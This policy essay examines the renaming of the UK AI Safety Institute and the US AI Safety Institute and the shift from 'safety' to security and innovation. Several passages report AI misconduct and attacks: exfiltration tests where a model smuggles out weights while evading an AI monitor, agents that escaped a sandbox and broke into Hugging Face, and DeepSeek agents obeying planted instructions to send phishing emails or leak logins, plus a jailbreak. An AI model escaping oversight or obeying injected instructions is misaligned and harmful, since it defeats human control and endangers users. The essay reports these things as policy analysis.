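| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Ministers named help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight | Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks; governments agreed to work on risk thresholds |
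| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | None named | Initiatives on public-interest AI, jobs and energy; nothing new on severe risk |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary company promises on usage data and on testing models in more languages |

Seoul is the hardest of the four summits to fit into a story of decline. The governments there gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety, so the agenda had begun to broaden nine months before Paris. Yet the companies made more demanding safety promises than they had at Bletchley. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. A company might decide, for example, not to release a model able to guide a novice through making a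 biological weapon. The promises were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, so the French organisers could have used the main programme to compare them and ask which companies had kept their word. Instead, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported, the presentations took place in hotels. The breadth of the French agenda does not by itself explain why severe risk nearly disappeared from it, because the Seoul summit had also widened its agenda and still left room for the subject.

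India kept the broad approach in 2026 and emphasized access and development. More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and required little of its signatories.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) group the summit titles with the renamed institutes as signs of a common move away from treating pre-release testing for catastrophic risk as the main public concern. They also hold that each change had its own cause. Their paper is about testing methods and makes this point only in passing, but it fits the chronology better than the idea of a single turn at Paris.

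### The report that kept the word "safety"

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and the UK institute provided the secretariat. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, and the first full report followed in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

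The International AI Safety Report divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to jobs. It listed cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

The organisers of the Paris summit gave the *International AI Safety Report* what Ó hÉigeartaigh called "a back room". The summit's statement does not mention the report, although the signatories reaffirmed a plan for a separate United Nations scientific panel on AI. A second full edition came out under the same name in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, with continued support from the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute. The scientific work commissioned for the summits thus kept the word "safety" after the summits had dropped it, but a report that delegates do not discuss in the main hall is less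 likely to influence what they agree.

### Cause or occasion

Calling Paris a turning point could mean that it caused governments to change their policies, or that they used it to make earlier changes public. Reactions at the time are good evidence that people noticed a change but weak evidence of what produced it, so they cannot settle which meaning is right. On the day Vance gave his speech, before any government could have responded, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, credited the speech with having "reset the global dialogue". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" from the safety focus of the earlier summits, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

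The change came first in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and had also addressed discrimination and civil liberties. In its July 2024 election platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that told officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and to write an AI action plan.

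In Paris, Vance referred to this new order and said the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He was explaining to foreign governments a policy that his own government had already adopted. Without the summit, the Biden order would still have been revoked and the plan would still have been under way.

France chose the title "AI Action Summit" in 2024, before the American election, so Trump's victory cannot explain the title. It may help explain the summit's tone, since Macron compared French investment with the American Stargate data-centre project and spoke of catching up with the rest of the world.

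Britain is the most difficult case. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out to build data centres faster through AI Growth Zones and to spread AI through the economy and public services. The plan explains why Peter Kyle talked of unleashing AI and growing the economy when he announced the institute's new name, but not why the name changed, because the plan recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute under its old name.

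Meyer saw the change of name as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The two governments' positions are most alike on bias and free speech, which the British government excluded from the institute's work three days after Vance had attacked AI systems for promoting social agendas. But the new name came with defence and Home Office partnerships, which departments seldom settle in three days, so the decision was probably made before the speech. British ministers had known the American election result since November and could still have made the decision with the new administration in mind. The available evidence does not show whether they did.

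Meyer went further and suggested that the institute no longer appeared concerned with AI running out of control. But Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", which is evidence against Meyer's suggestion as a description of government policy.

The Paris summit, then, did not cause the change in American policy, and it probably did not cause the British one either. It affected the summit series more directly. The French organisers moved severe risk out of the main programme just as the promises companies had made in Seoul fell due, and the United States and Britain, which had set up the first government institutes, did not sign the final statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, which he attributed to "post-election political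 realities". He advised against trying to steer the next summit back to Bletchley's goals and wanted separate talks on safety and security, limited to the most advanced models. He thought Washington would accept such a narrow process more readily.

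## The British government's case: the new name describes the work already done

Peter Kyle explained the new name in his Munich speech of 14 February 2025, and again on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, and in a written statement to Parliament. He argued that the institute's scientists already worked on the most serious dangers of AI, that these were mainly dangers to security, and that the name should match the work. Outsiders can check much of this against the lists of research the institute published before and after the change.

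### Kyle's argument

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle began with harms that people were already suffering. He said that state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code, and that attackers had stolen $25 million by using live deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses of real people) to imitate bank officials on a video call. He then said the institute's tests had shown that in 2024 AI models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that every model tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. The second finding makes the first more worrying, because a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent is less dangerous if it reliably refuses, and the tests suggested that no model's refusals were reliable.

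Kyle concluded that the most serious risks have security implications, and he included risks from AI itself as well as from human attackers. The institute's scientists would also study how AI could undermine human control, and he told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves". In all three documents, however, he treated weapons and crime as current problems and the models themselves as a future one.

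Like Hogarth, he also claimed that security had been the focus all along. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In its press release of 14 February, the UK government had presented this emphasis as new. It called the change a "reset" and announced that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of its approach to AI from that day. Ten days later, Kyle wrote in his statement that they would "continue to be a driving principle".

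Kyle also wanted a narrower remit. He said in Munich that the institute's staff were scientists and that it was not for them to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He did not mention a shortage of experts, but the institute's own papers support a narrower remit on practical grounds. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute acknowledged that it could not test every released model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, first published in October 2024 under the institute's old name, explained that automated tests take a few days, while full red teaming by experts can take several weeks. If a company offers a model for three weeks before release, testing each extra subject leaves less time for the others. Universities can test chatbots for biased advice, but they cannot run tests that require classified knowledge about weapons.

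This is a good argument for setting priorities but a weaker one for using the word "security", because the institute could have set the same priorities under its old name.

Finally, Kyle argued that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so "security and innovation go hand in hand". In his view, government scientists help the economy adopt AI by finding dangers early, and he stressed that their testing was not a barrier to market access. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had made almost the same argument in the institute's 2023 founding paper, writing that improving the *safety* of advanced AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". The argument explains why a government that wants growth would keep the institute, but not why it would rename it.

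In his letter, Kyle added that the change met public expectations of such a body. He cited no survey.

### The definitions of 2023

The department's founding paper gave working definitions of both words that are awkward for Kyle's argument. It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who might damage them, steal them or leak information about them.

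Under these definitions, a scientist who tests whether a chatbot would help a terrorist or a fraudster is doing safety work. Only part of the institute's research, such as its attacks on models' safeguards, comes close to meeting the definition of security. The old name was accurate in the government's own terms, and the new one is accurate only if "security" includes protecting the public from AI-enabled attackers. Kyle plainly used it in that sense, but he did not tell Parliament that the meaning had changed.

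### Had the focus always been on security?

Much of the early record supports Hogarth. Before the Bletchley Park summit, government researchers and the security firm Trail of Bits examined whether AI models could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and concluded that they might help with a limited number of tasks. The researchers also gave a series of models 101 questions on microbiology and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. When the AI Safety Institute set out its testing programme in February 2024, its misuse work concentrated on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. On its first anniversary, in November 2024, the institute had evaluated 16 models and wrote that it focused on "the gravest of risks".

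The word "always" is harder to defend. Societal impacts was one of the institute's four workstreams in February 2024, and the institute presented an experiment on bias as an example of its early work. Researchers asked a model for career advice for an invented teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when they described the parents as affluent, but 13% of the time when they described them as less affluent. In the second case, it usually suggested becoming a historian instead. This kind of harm involves no attacker and has no obvious bearing on national security.

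However, the institute was already moving away from such experiments. In the same paper, it announced that its next studies of societal impacts would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. By October 2024 it described this research as studying whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe, and did not mention bias. Its societal impacts team had also begun to consider criminal misuse, four months before Kyle announced a team for it. Hogarth's description therefore fits most of the institute's testing, and fits it better in late 2024 than at the start.

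### The remit before and after

The table compares the institute's papers from November 2023 to November 2024 with Kyle's three documents and the research agenda that the institute published in May 2025.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | To give governments an "empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems" (November 2024) | To give governments a "scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" |
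| Named risks | Chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, weak safeguards, harms to society including bias | The same dangers, with fraud and child sexual abuse added and bias and free speech excluded |
| Research areas | Misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, safeguards | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence, safeguards, control, alignment, and two areas on testing methods |
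| Work on crime | One topic for the societal impacts team | A separate criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Defence laboratory | A general promise to draw on defence specialists | The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helps to assess models' scientific abilities |
| Cyber security centre | A general promise to draw on national security specialists | The institute builds on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre |
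| Models in scope | The most advanced models, including open-source ones | The same, with an instruction to test models from any country |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Power over releases | None | None |

Some of the changes were smaller than they looked. Open models had been in scope since 2023, so when Kyle said he had instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", only the emphasis on country of origin was new. The same speech mentioned the recent surprise of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Kyle would share the test results with allies but not with the public. The work with the defence laboratory may not have been entirely new either. The press release announced it as future work, but Kyle's letter described scientists who already "collaborate closely" with the laboratory.

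### The criminal misuse team

The clearest addition was the criminal misuse team, which studies how much AI helps people commit crimes beyond what they could manage with an ordinary internet search. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a test in which researchers and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from a company without being caught by its internal controls or auditors. They reworded each request many times and gave the different versions to a range of models. Another AI model graded each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. A model that gives many substantial answers has been poorly trained to refuse, and the team reports such gaps to the developer.

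The institute acknowledged that the early tests covered only single text requests and measured whether a model complied. They did not measure whether the advice would work. A model that gave useless advice on embezzlement would look as bad as one that gave expert advice, if the grader judged the answer substantial. To measure actual help, the team planned studies in which some people attempt long tasks with an AI model and others with internet search alone.

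The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how the researchers expect AI to make crime worse. Realistic audio and video make impersonation easier, better planning helps criminals adapt their methods, and AI agents could sustain large-scale fraud without human supervision. The team also examines anonymised records of how people use AI models to find real attempts at misuse, and asks specialists in serious crime to role-play as criminals.

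The team took time to build. Kyle had presented AI-made images of child sexual abuse as one of its first subjects, citing a fourfold rise in reports of such material within a year. But in May the institute listed the subject as an "emerging area" it was exploring. In July, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was advertising for someone to lead the work on criminal misuse.

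### Whether the work changed

The institute's research agenda, which the technology trade association techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, was the first real test of Kyle's promise that the work "won't change". In it, the institute kept all its main lines of testing and also described a good deal of work that has little to do with criminals or hostile states.

The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system must smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without being detected by another AI model. Separate teams worked on control, meaning ways to restrict and monitor an AI system that may be misaligned, and on alignment, which aimed to keep AI systems honest even if they become far more capable than people. The human influence team studied, among other things, the one-sided emotional bonds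 people form with chatbots. Work on societal resilience was new in 2025 and covered dangers such as over-reliance on AI, labour market disruption and instability when many AI agents trade with one another.

This is strong evidence against two early press reports. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, and Meyer suspected that it would drop its work on loss of control. Both pieces appeared within a day or so of the announcement, before the institute had published any new plans.

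The agenda is also a problem for the government's claim that the new name describes the work. It covers risks that can arise without an attack, such as lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots or the labour market changing too fast. The institute called its staff the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research", which describes the work more accurately than either of its names.

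A research agenda shows only the plans an organisation is willing to publish. The institute left out its work on chemistry and biology as too sensitive, so outsiders cannot compare the size of that programme with the rest. It also wrote that its research had evolved partly in response to "government and international priorities", so political influence is possible. But the programme was still broad in 2026, when the AI Security Institute listed alignment, control, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. That year it published a report in May on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and a test in June of whether they say they are AI when a user asks.

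### Other explanations

If the institute was going to continue most of its work, the government had no pressing scientific reason to rename it in February 2025. Journalists and critics have suggested political and commercial reasons, which could all be true at once.

One possible motive for the new name is a wish to please Washington. The day before Kyle's speech, Axios' *UK renames AI safety institute* (2025) reported the plan, citing unnamed sources, and connected it with the Trump administration's move away from safety as a primary goal. Most of the evidence for a British motive comes from a different decision, the delay of a planned bill that would require AI companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had put the bill off until at least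 the summer of 2025 and were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly from American companies. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*, anonymous Labour sources had told the Guardian that the delay was an attempt to please the Trump administration. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who may be the same people.

If those sources were right, ministers were thinking about American reactions to their AI policy at about the time they renamed the institute. One can reasonably infer that they chose the name with those reactions in mind. Kyle's speech gives this some support, since he praised American companies for taking the lead on security risks and said the institute was not looking into freedom of speech. But he also warned at length about losing control of AI, a subject Vance had avoided. A later White House memorandum of understanding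 with Britain committed CAISI and the AI Security Institute to a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The new name suited that partnership, but this does not show that British ministers had planned it that way.

The government stated its growth agenda openly, in the headline of its press release. Ministers promised that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed its spread through the economy. Axios quoted Kyle as calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Computing inferred that Britain, like the United States, would seek growth through unregulated innovation. That goes further than Kyle's documents, in which he wanted more models tested and presented testing as a condition of growth. Ministers may have chosen the new word because they thought investors heard "safety" as a promise of regulation and "security" as a promise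 of protection, but none of them said so.

The weakest explanation is the agreement with Anthropic, announced in the same press release. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) set out plans to explore how AI could help people find public information and services online. The government would also use Anthropic's data on how people use its models at work, and the company would continue its research with the institute on AI capabilities and security risks. The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding, and the government's new Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, had negotiated it.

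Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the agreement on 13 February, and the published text already uses the name AI Security Institute. Either the negotiators knew the new name in advance or officials corrected the text before publishing it. Apart from this and the shared announcement, nothing connects the agreement with the choice of name. The agreement was also the first of a series. That July, the government published a similar one, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), with no name change to announce.

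Anthropic had no obvious interest in removing the word "safety". When the government later chose it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, Anthropic advertised the project as one that "puts safety first". The agreement does raise a separate concern about independence, which would have been the same under the institute's old name. The government was preparing to rely on a company whose models the institute tests.

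## The American government's case: standards, innovation and leadership in place of safety

The American government presented its new name as a break with the past, whereas the British government had presented its own as a better description of existing work. When Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce called it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" and described the change as a "reform" of the US AISI. Yet much of the testing Lutnick assigned to the centre had begun under President Biden. The clearer changes were in the reasons he gave for the work and in the tasks that concerned other countries.

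### Lutnick's list of tasks

Lutnick made CAISI the federal government's main contact for industry on testing and joint research. A company with a new model could go to one office instead of approaching the government's experts on hacking, nerve agents and disease separately. CAISI would develop test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

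The centre would also write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help companies develop voluntary standards. A standard might describe how to test that an AI office assistant ignores instructions hidden in an email. Companies could legally decline to follow it, although a customer might require it in a contract.

CAISI's own evaluations would be unclassified and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Lutnick did not define the term, but he gave cyber, biological and chemical dangers as examples. He more likely meant risks that a test can reveal than risks that have already caused harm, since no biological attack planned with a chatbot was publicly known. Scientists can test for chemical risks, for example, by asking a model about dangerous chemistry and grading its answers. But researchers can also test whether a model deceives its operators or tries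 to copy itself, so if this reading is right, Lutnick set priorities for the centre without ruling out work on misalignment.

He was more specific about foreign AI. Besides comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for backdoors, the centre would track the adoption of foreign systems, assess international competition, and look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. A hospital considering a free Chinese model, for instance, could consult the centre's findings first.

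The last task was diplomatic. CAISI would oppose foreign rules that the department considered burdensome, and work with another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, to secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The commercial reason for seeking international standards is that without them, companies may have to pay for a different test in each country. But opposing foreign rules can conflict with setting international standards. Foreign governments are more likely to trust a test method if they believe it was chosen for accuracy, which is harder to believe when the same office is trying to protect American companies from their rules.

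### Where security enters the mandate

The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". "Standards" fits the work of NIST, the centre's parent agency, which keeps official US time and has set widely used encryption standards. "Innovation" reflects the administration's aim.

In the department's announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. MeriTalk reported that Lutnick had indicated the change would not mean abandoning safety concerns, but the announcement contains no such promise.

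The center's tasks involve security in several ways. The guidelines are meant to protect AI systems, the tests for hacking and weapons to protect the public, and the comparisons with adversaries to serve national strategy. Lutnick made security part of the center's work but, unlike British ministers with their institute, left the word out of its name.

### The administration's reasons

The administration's reasoning began with leadership. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) explains the first AI order of Trump's new term, signed that January. It gives the aims as removing "harmful barriers" to American leadership in AI and writing a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". It also notes that Trump signed an order in 2019 recognising that this leadership was important to the country's economic and national security,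 a view in which staying ahead helps keep the country safe.

The second part of the reasoning was suspicion of what Biden's officials had done in the name of protecting people. In their 2024 platform, quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), Republicans said Biden's AI order hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. They promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead.

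Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He named national security as the disguise, whereas the platform and Vance's speech in Paris fit the usual summary that the administration saw *safety* as the disguise. He gave no example of such censorship. The closest official account came the following month, when Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the danger was biased output driven by ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion "at the cost of accuracy".

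The American government argues that officials who are allowed to act against harm will gradually widen its meaning to include opinions they dislike. It also argues that their rules slow companies down, which lets rivals such as China catch up. If an adversary takes the lead, the argument goes, other countries will come to depend on its AI, with whatever propaganda or hidden access it contains. The government concludes that a government should test for a few serious dangers and otherwise help its own companies win.

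The first step has some basis in the American institute's history, since its tasks in 2023 included mitigating algorithmic discrimination. People disagree about whether that was a political intrusion or a proper part of the job. The complaint about regulation is harder to apply to the US AISI, which had no power over model releases. Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited", but he lifted no binding rule when he renamed the institute, because Trump had already revoked the reporting duties in Biden's order.

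The argument about adversaries does not show how much testing American models need. A government can believe that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous and also worry about its own companies' systems. The agents that escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's, and an American lead over China would not have contained them.

### Whether national security standards bind innovators

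After his complaint about national security, Lutnick promised that CAISI would ensure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick wanted companies to meet national security standards without being limited by them.

The two sentences are consistent if Lutnick meant different standards in each. "These standards" would then be the censorship and regulation he accused his predecessors of disguising, and "our" standards would be narrower tests for dangers such as help with chemical weapons. The sentences could also be consistent because the system is voluntary, so a company can use the centre's tests to find weaknesses and still decide for itself what to release.

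Neither answer fully solves the problem. Lutnick did not explain how to tell a genuine security standard from a rule disguised as one, so companies could not know which of the old institute's tests he rejected. CAISI also cannot "ensure" that anything meets the standards if they are voluntary.

### Security work under President Biden

National security was part of the institute's mandate before it was renamed. In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden made the US AISI the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. He told it to seek access to at least two frontier models before their release and to test whether they could help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious behaviour autonomously.

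The institute set up the TRAINS taskforce less than a month later. Its initial members included the National Security Agency, the federal cyber-security agency CISA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST. They would share staff expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and hold joint red-teaming exercises. They were to study critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

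Biden's officials described TRAINS in language similar to Lutnick's. They wanted to "maintain American leadership in AI development" and to prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation. But they also called the taskforce part of a "whole-of-government approach to AI safety". They saw safety, security and leadership as compatible goals, and the Trump administration kept security and leadership.

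| Task | Under Biden | In Lutnick's list of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for AI companies | Given to the US AISI in October 2024 | Kept |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Kept |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes, with TRAINS | Kept and named as examples of the main focus |
| Tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Yes, with TRAINS | Not named, though TRAINS continued |
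| Tests for autonomous malicious behaviour | Requested in the October 2024 memorandum | Not named |
| Work on algorithmic discrimination | Among the institute's tasks in 2023 | Not named |
| Comparison of American and adversary systems | Not a stated task | Added |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | Not a stated task | Added |

The table helps explain why two informed observers read the same announcement so differently. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the body's primary role "more or less the same", which is accurate for its contacts with companies and its tests for weapons. Carvao, in a July 2025 article, saw a "pivot between two competing visions", from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Carvao's description better fits the tasks Lutnick added and those he did not mention.

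### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI put the new tasks into practice in its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. The centre used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

In the performance tests, the largest gap was in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

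Other tests measured resistance to attack. In one, the researchers gave AI agents ordinary jobs in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails or gave away a user's login details. In another, the researchers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, against 8% for the American reference models.

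CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report a political attack presented as science, and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or of data being sent to China. He was right that weak safeguards are different from a backdoor. A model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is poorly defended, but its developer may not have intended that.

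The criticism that CAISI mixed measurement with competition is stronger for some tests than for others. The hijacking result would matter to any company choosing an office assistant, whatever country the model came from, and CAISI made the comparison fairer by including gpt-oss, which anyone can download, like DeepSeek's models. The price comparison is also useful to buyers, but it has little to do with security and reads like advice to buy American. The political test is the most one-sided, because CAISI looked for the Chinese government's narratives but not the American government's, so an American model was very unlikely to score badly.

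CAISI had instructions both to assess foreign models and to promote American standards. This does not make its numbers false, but it gives readers reason to look closely at which tests it chose and which results Lutnick emphasised.

### The vocabulary after June 2025

The wording continued to change in 2026. In March, Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, presented five focus areas in slides from NIST (2026). The first three were supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy, supporting American AI abroad, and tracking competition with China. The last two were supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Kane did not list weapons tests, although the centre had not given them up.

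At the end of May, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together about 280 companies, universities and other organisations to work on measurement. It became the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected goals that now included innovation and adoption. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency was acting on a recommendation in the US AI Action Plan. However, one of the consortium's six new groups would study risks and impacts, and another would study the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. The British government, by contrast, had excluded bias from its own institute's work.

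In June 2026, Trump signed an order that addressed both AI innovation and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's aims, beginning with defending federal computer systems against cyberattacks. In the order, "security" meant protecting the government's own networks and critical infrastructure, and global leadership was the accompanying goal.

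Trump next dropped the word "artificial". On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word made the technology "sound fake", and a week later he signed an order on "Super Intelligence". In the text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he wrote that current systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and that the new term better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". In the section on the order's purpose, he mentioned creativity, science and medicine but no dangers.

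Agencies must use the new words in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits, and may not "acknowledge" the old ones in any applicable setting. They do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress to put into law and to advise whether it should replace the legal definition of AI.

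Hindustan Times saw the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. This motive is plausible, and Trump's complaint that "artificial" sounded fake supports it. But the new name could alarm people who know "superintelligence" from warnings about losing control of AI.

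The order has made official documents harder to read. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone, for example in making a weapon. A researcher outside the United States might not realise that "SI" in the title includes ordinary chatbots.

The Pentagon also changed its vocabulary. In November it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a founding member of TRAINS, the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the department told contractors existing programmes would continue. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve "decisive military superiority".

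### The centre's name and remit at the end of 2026

CAISI became CAISSI soon after the order, but its published list of functions was still essentially Lutnick's. The main uncertainty was who directed it. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

Some of the centre's new work closely matched Lutnick's original examples. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

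That month, the centre also issued ten voluntary practices with CISA and the National Security Agency for responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI models. The practices cover agents that act without instruction and undermine the rules or safeguards their operators have set, including those meant to preserve human oversight. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, notify the government, and confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work.

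This is close to the autonomous behaviour that the institute had to test for under Biden's memorandum and that Lutnick had left off his list. The centre could work on it without a new remit because the Hugging Face break-in had made the risk "demonstrable" in either sense. It framed the work as cyber-security and based the practices partly on NIST's existing guide to handling computer intrusions.

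## The case that the public lost protection: bias, fairness and free speech

When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks". Critics replied that bias is serious for the people it hurts, such as a woman whose job application a computer rejects because of her surname. They accused ministers of still protecting the public from terrorists and hackers but no longer from everyday unfairness.

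### The critics' argument

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that every government must deal with threats to national security. But he complained, UKAuthority reported, that ministers had promised to tackle a wide range of harms through the government's AI institute and had now dropped some without making clear who would take over. He pointed out that the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government had helped to produce, already treated bias as a well-established harm. Some of the dangers the government's institute still covered, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot, were hypothetical.

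Birtwistle also appealed to the government's own aims. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he recalled scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against the technology. Kyle wanted people to trust AI so that it would spread through the economy, but tests for nerve agents will not reassure someone whom a benefits computer has wrongly accused of fraud. Birtwistle also thought, contrary to Kyle, that the narrower focus was out of step with what the public wanted, though neither gave figures.

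Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told The Independent that if the government stopped looking at the data used to train AI models, the most powerful internet platforms would make decisions about that data alone. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported that Full Fact also regretted the move away from transparency.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the government institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but feared that superficial tests would clear such systems before they were ready. She wanted the testing kept separate from industry partnerships.

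By October 2025 the criticism had widened from the institute to the government's whole AI programme. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, that the AI Opportunities Action Plan did not mention human rights. The witness added that ministers meant their promised AI bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported a warning from the same inquiry that AI's harms are "highly scalable". A single biased program can mistreat everyone in the country who applies, far more people than one prejudiced official could deal with.

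### Errors in policing, benefits and sentencing

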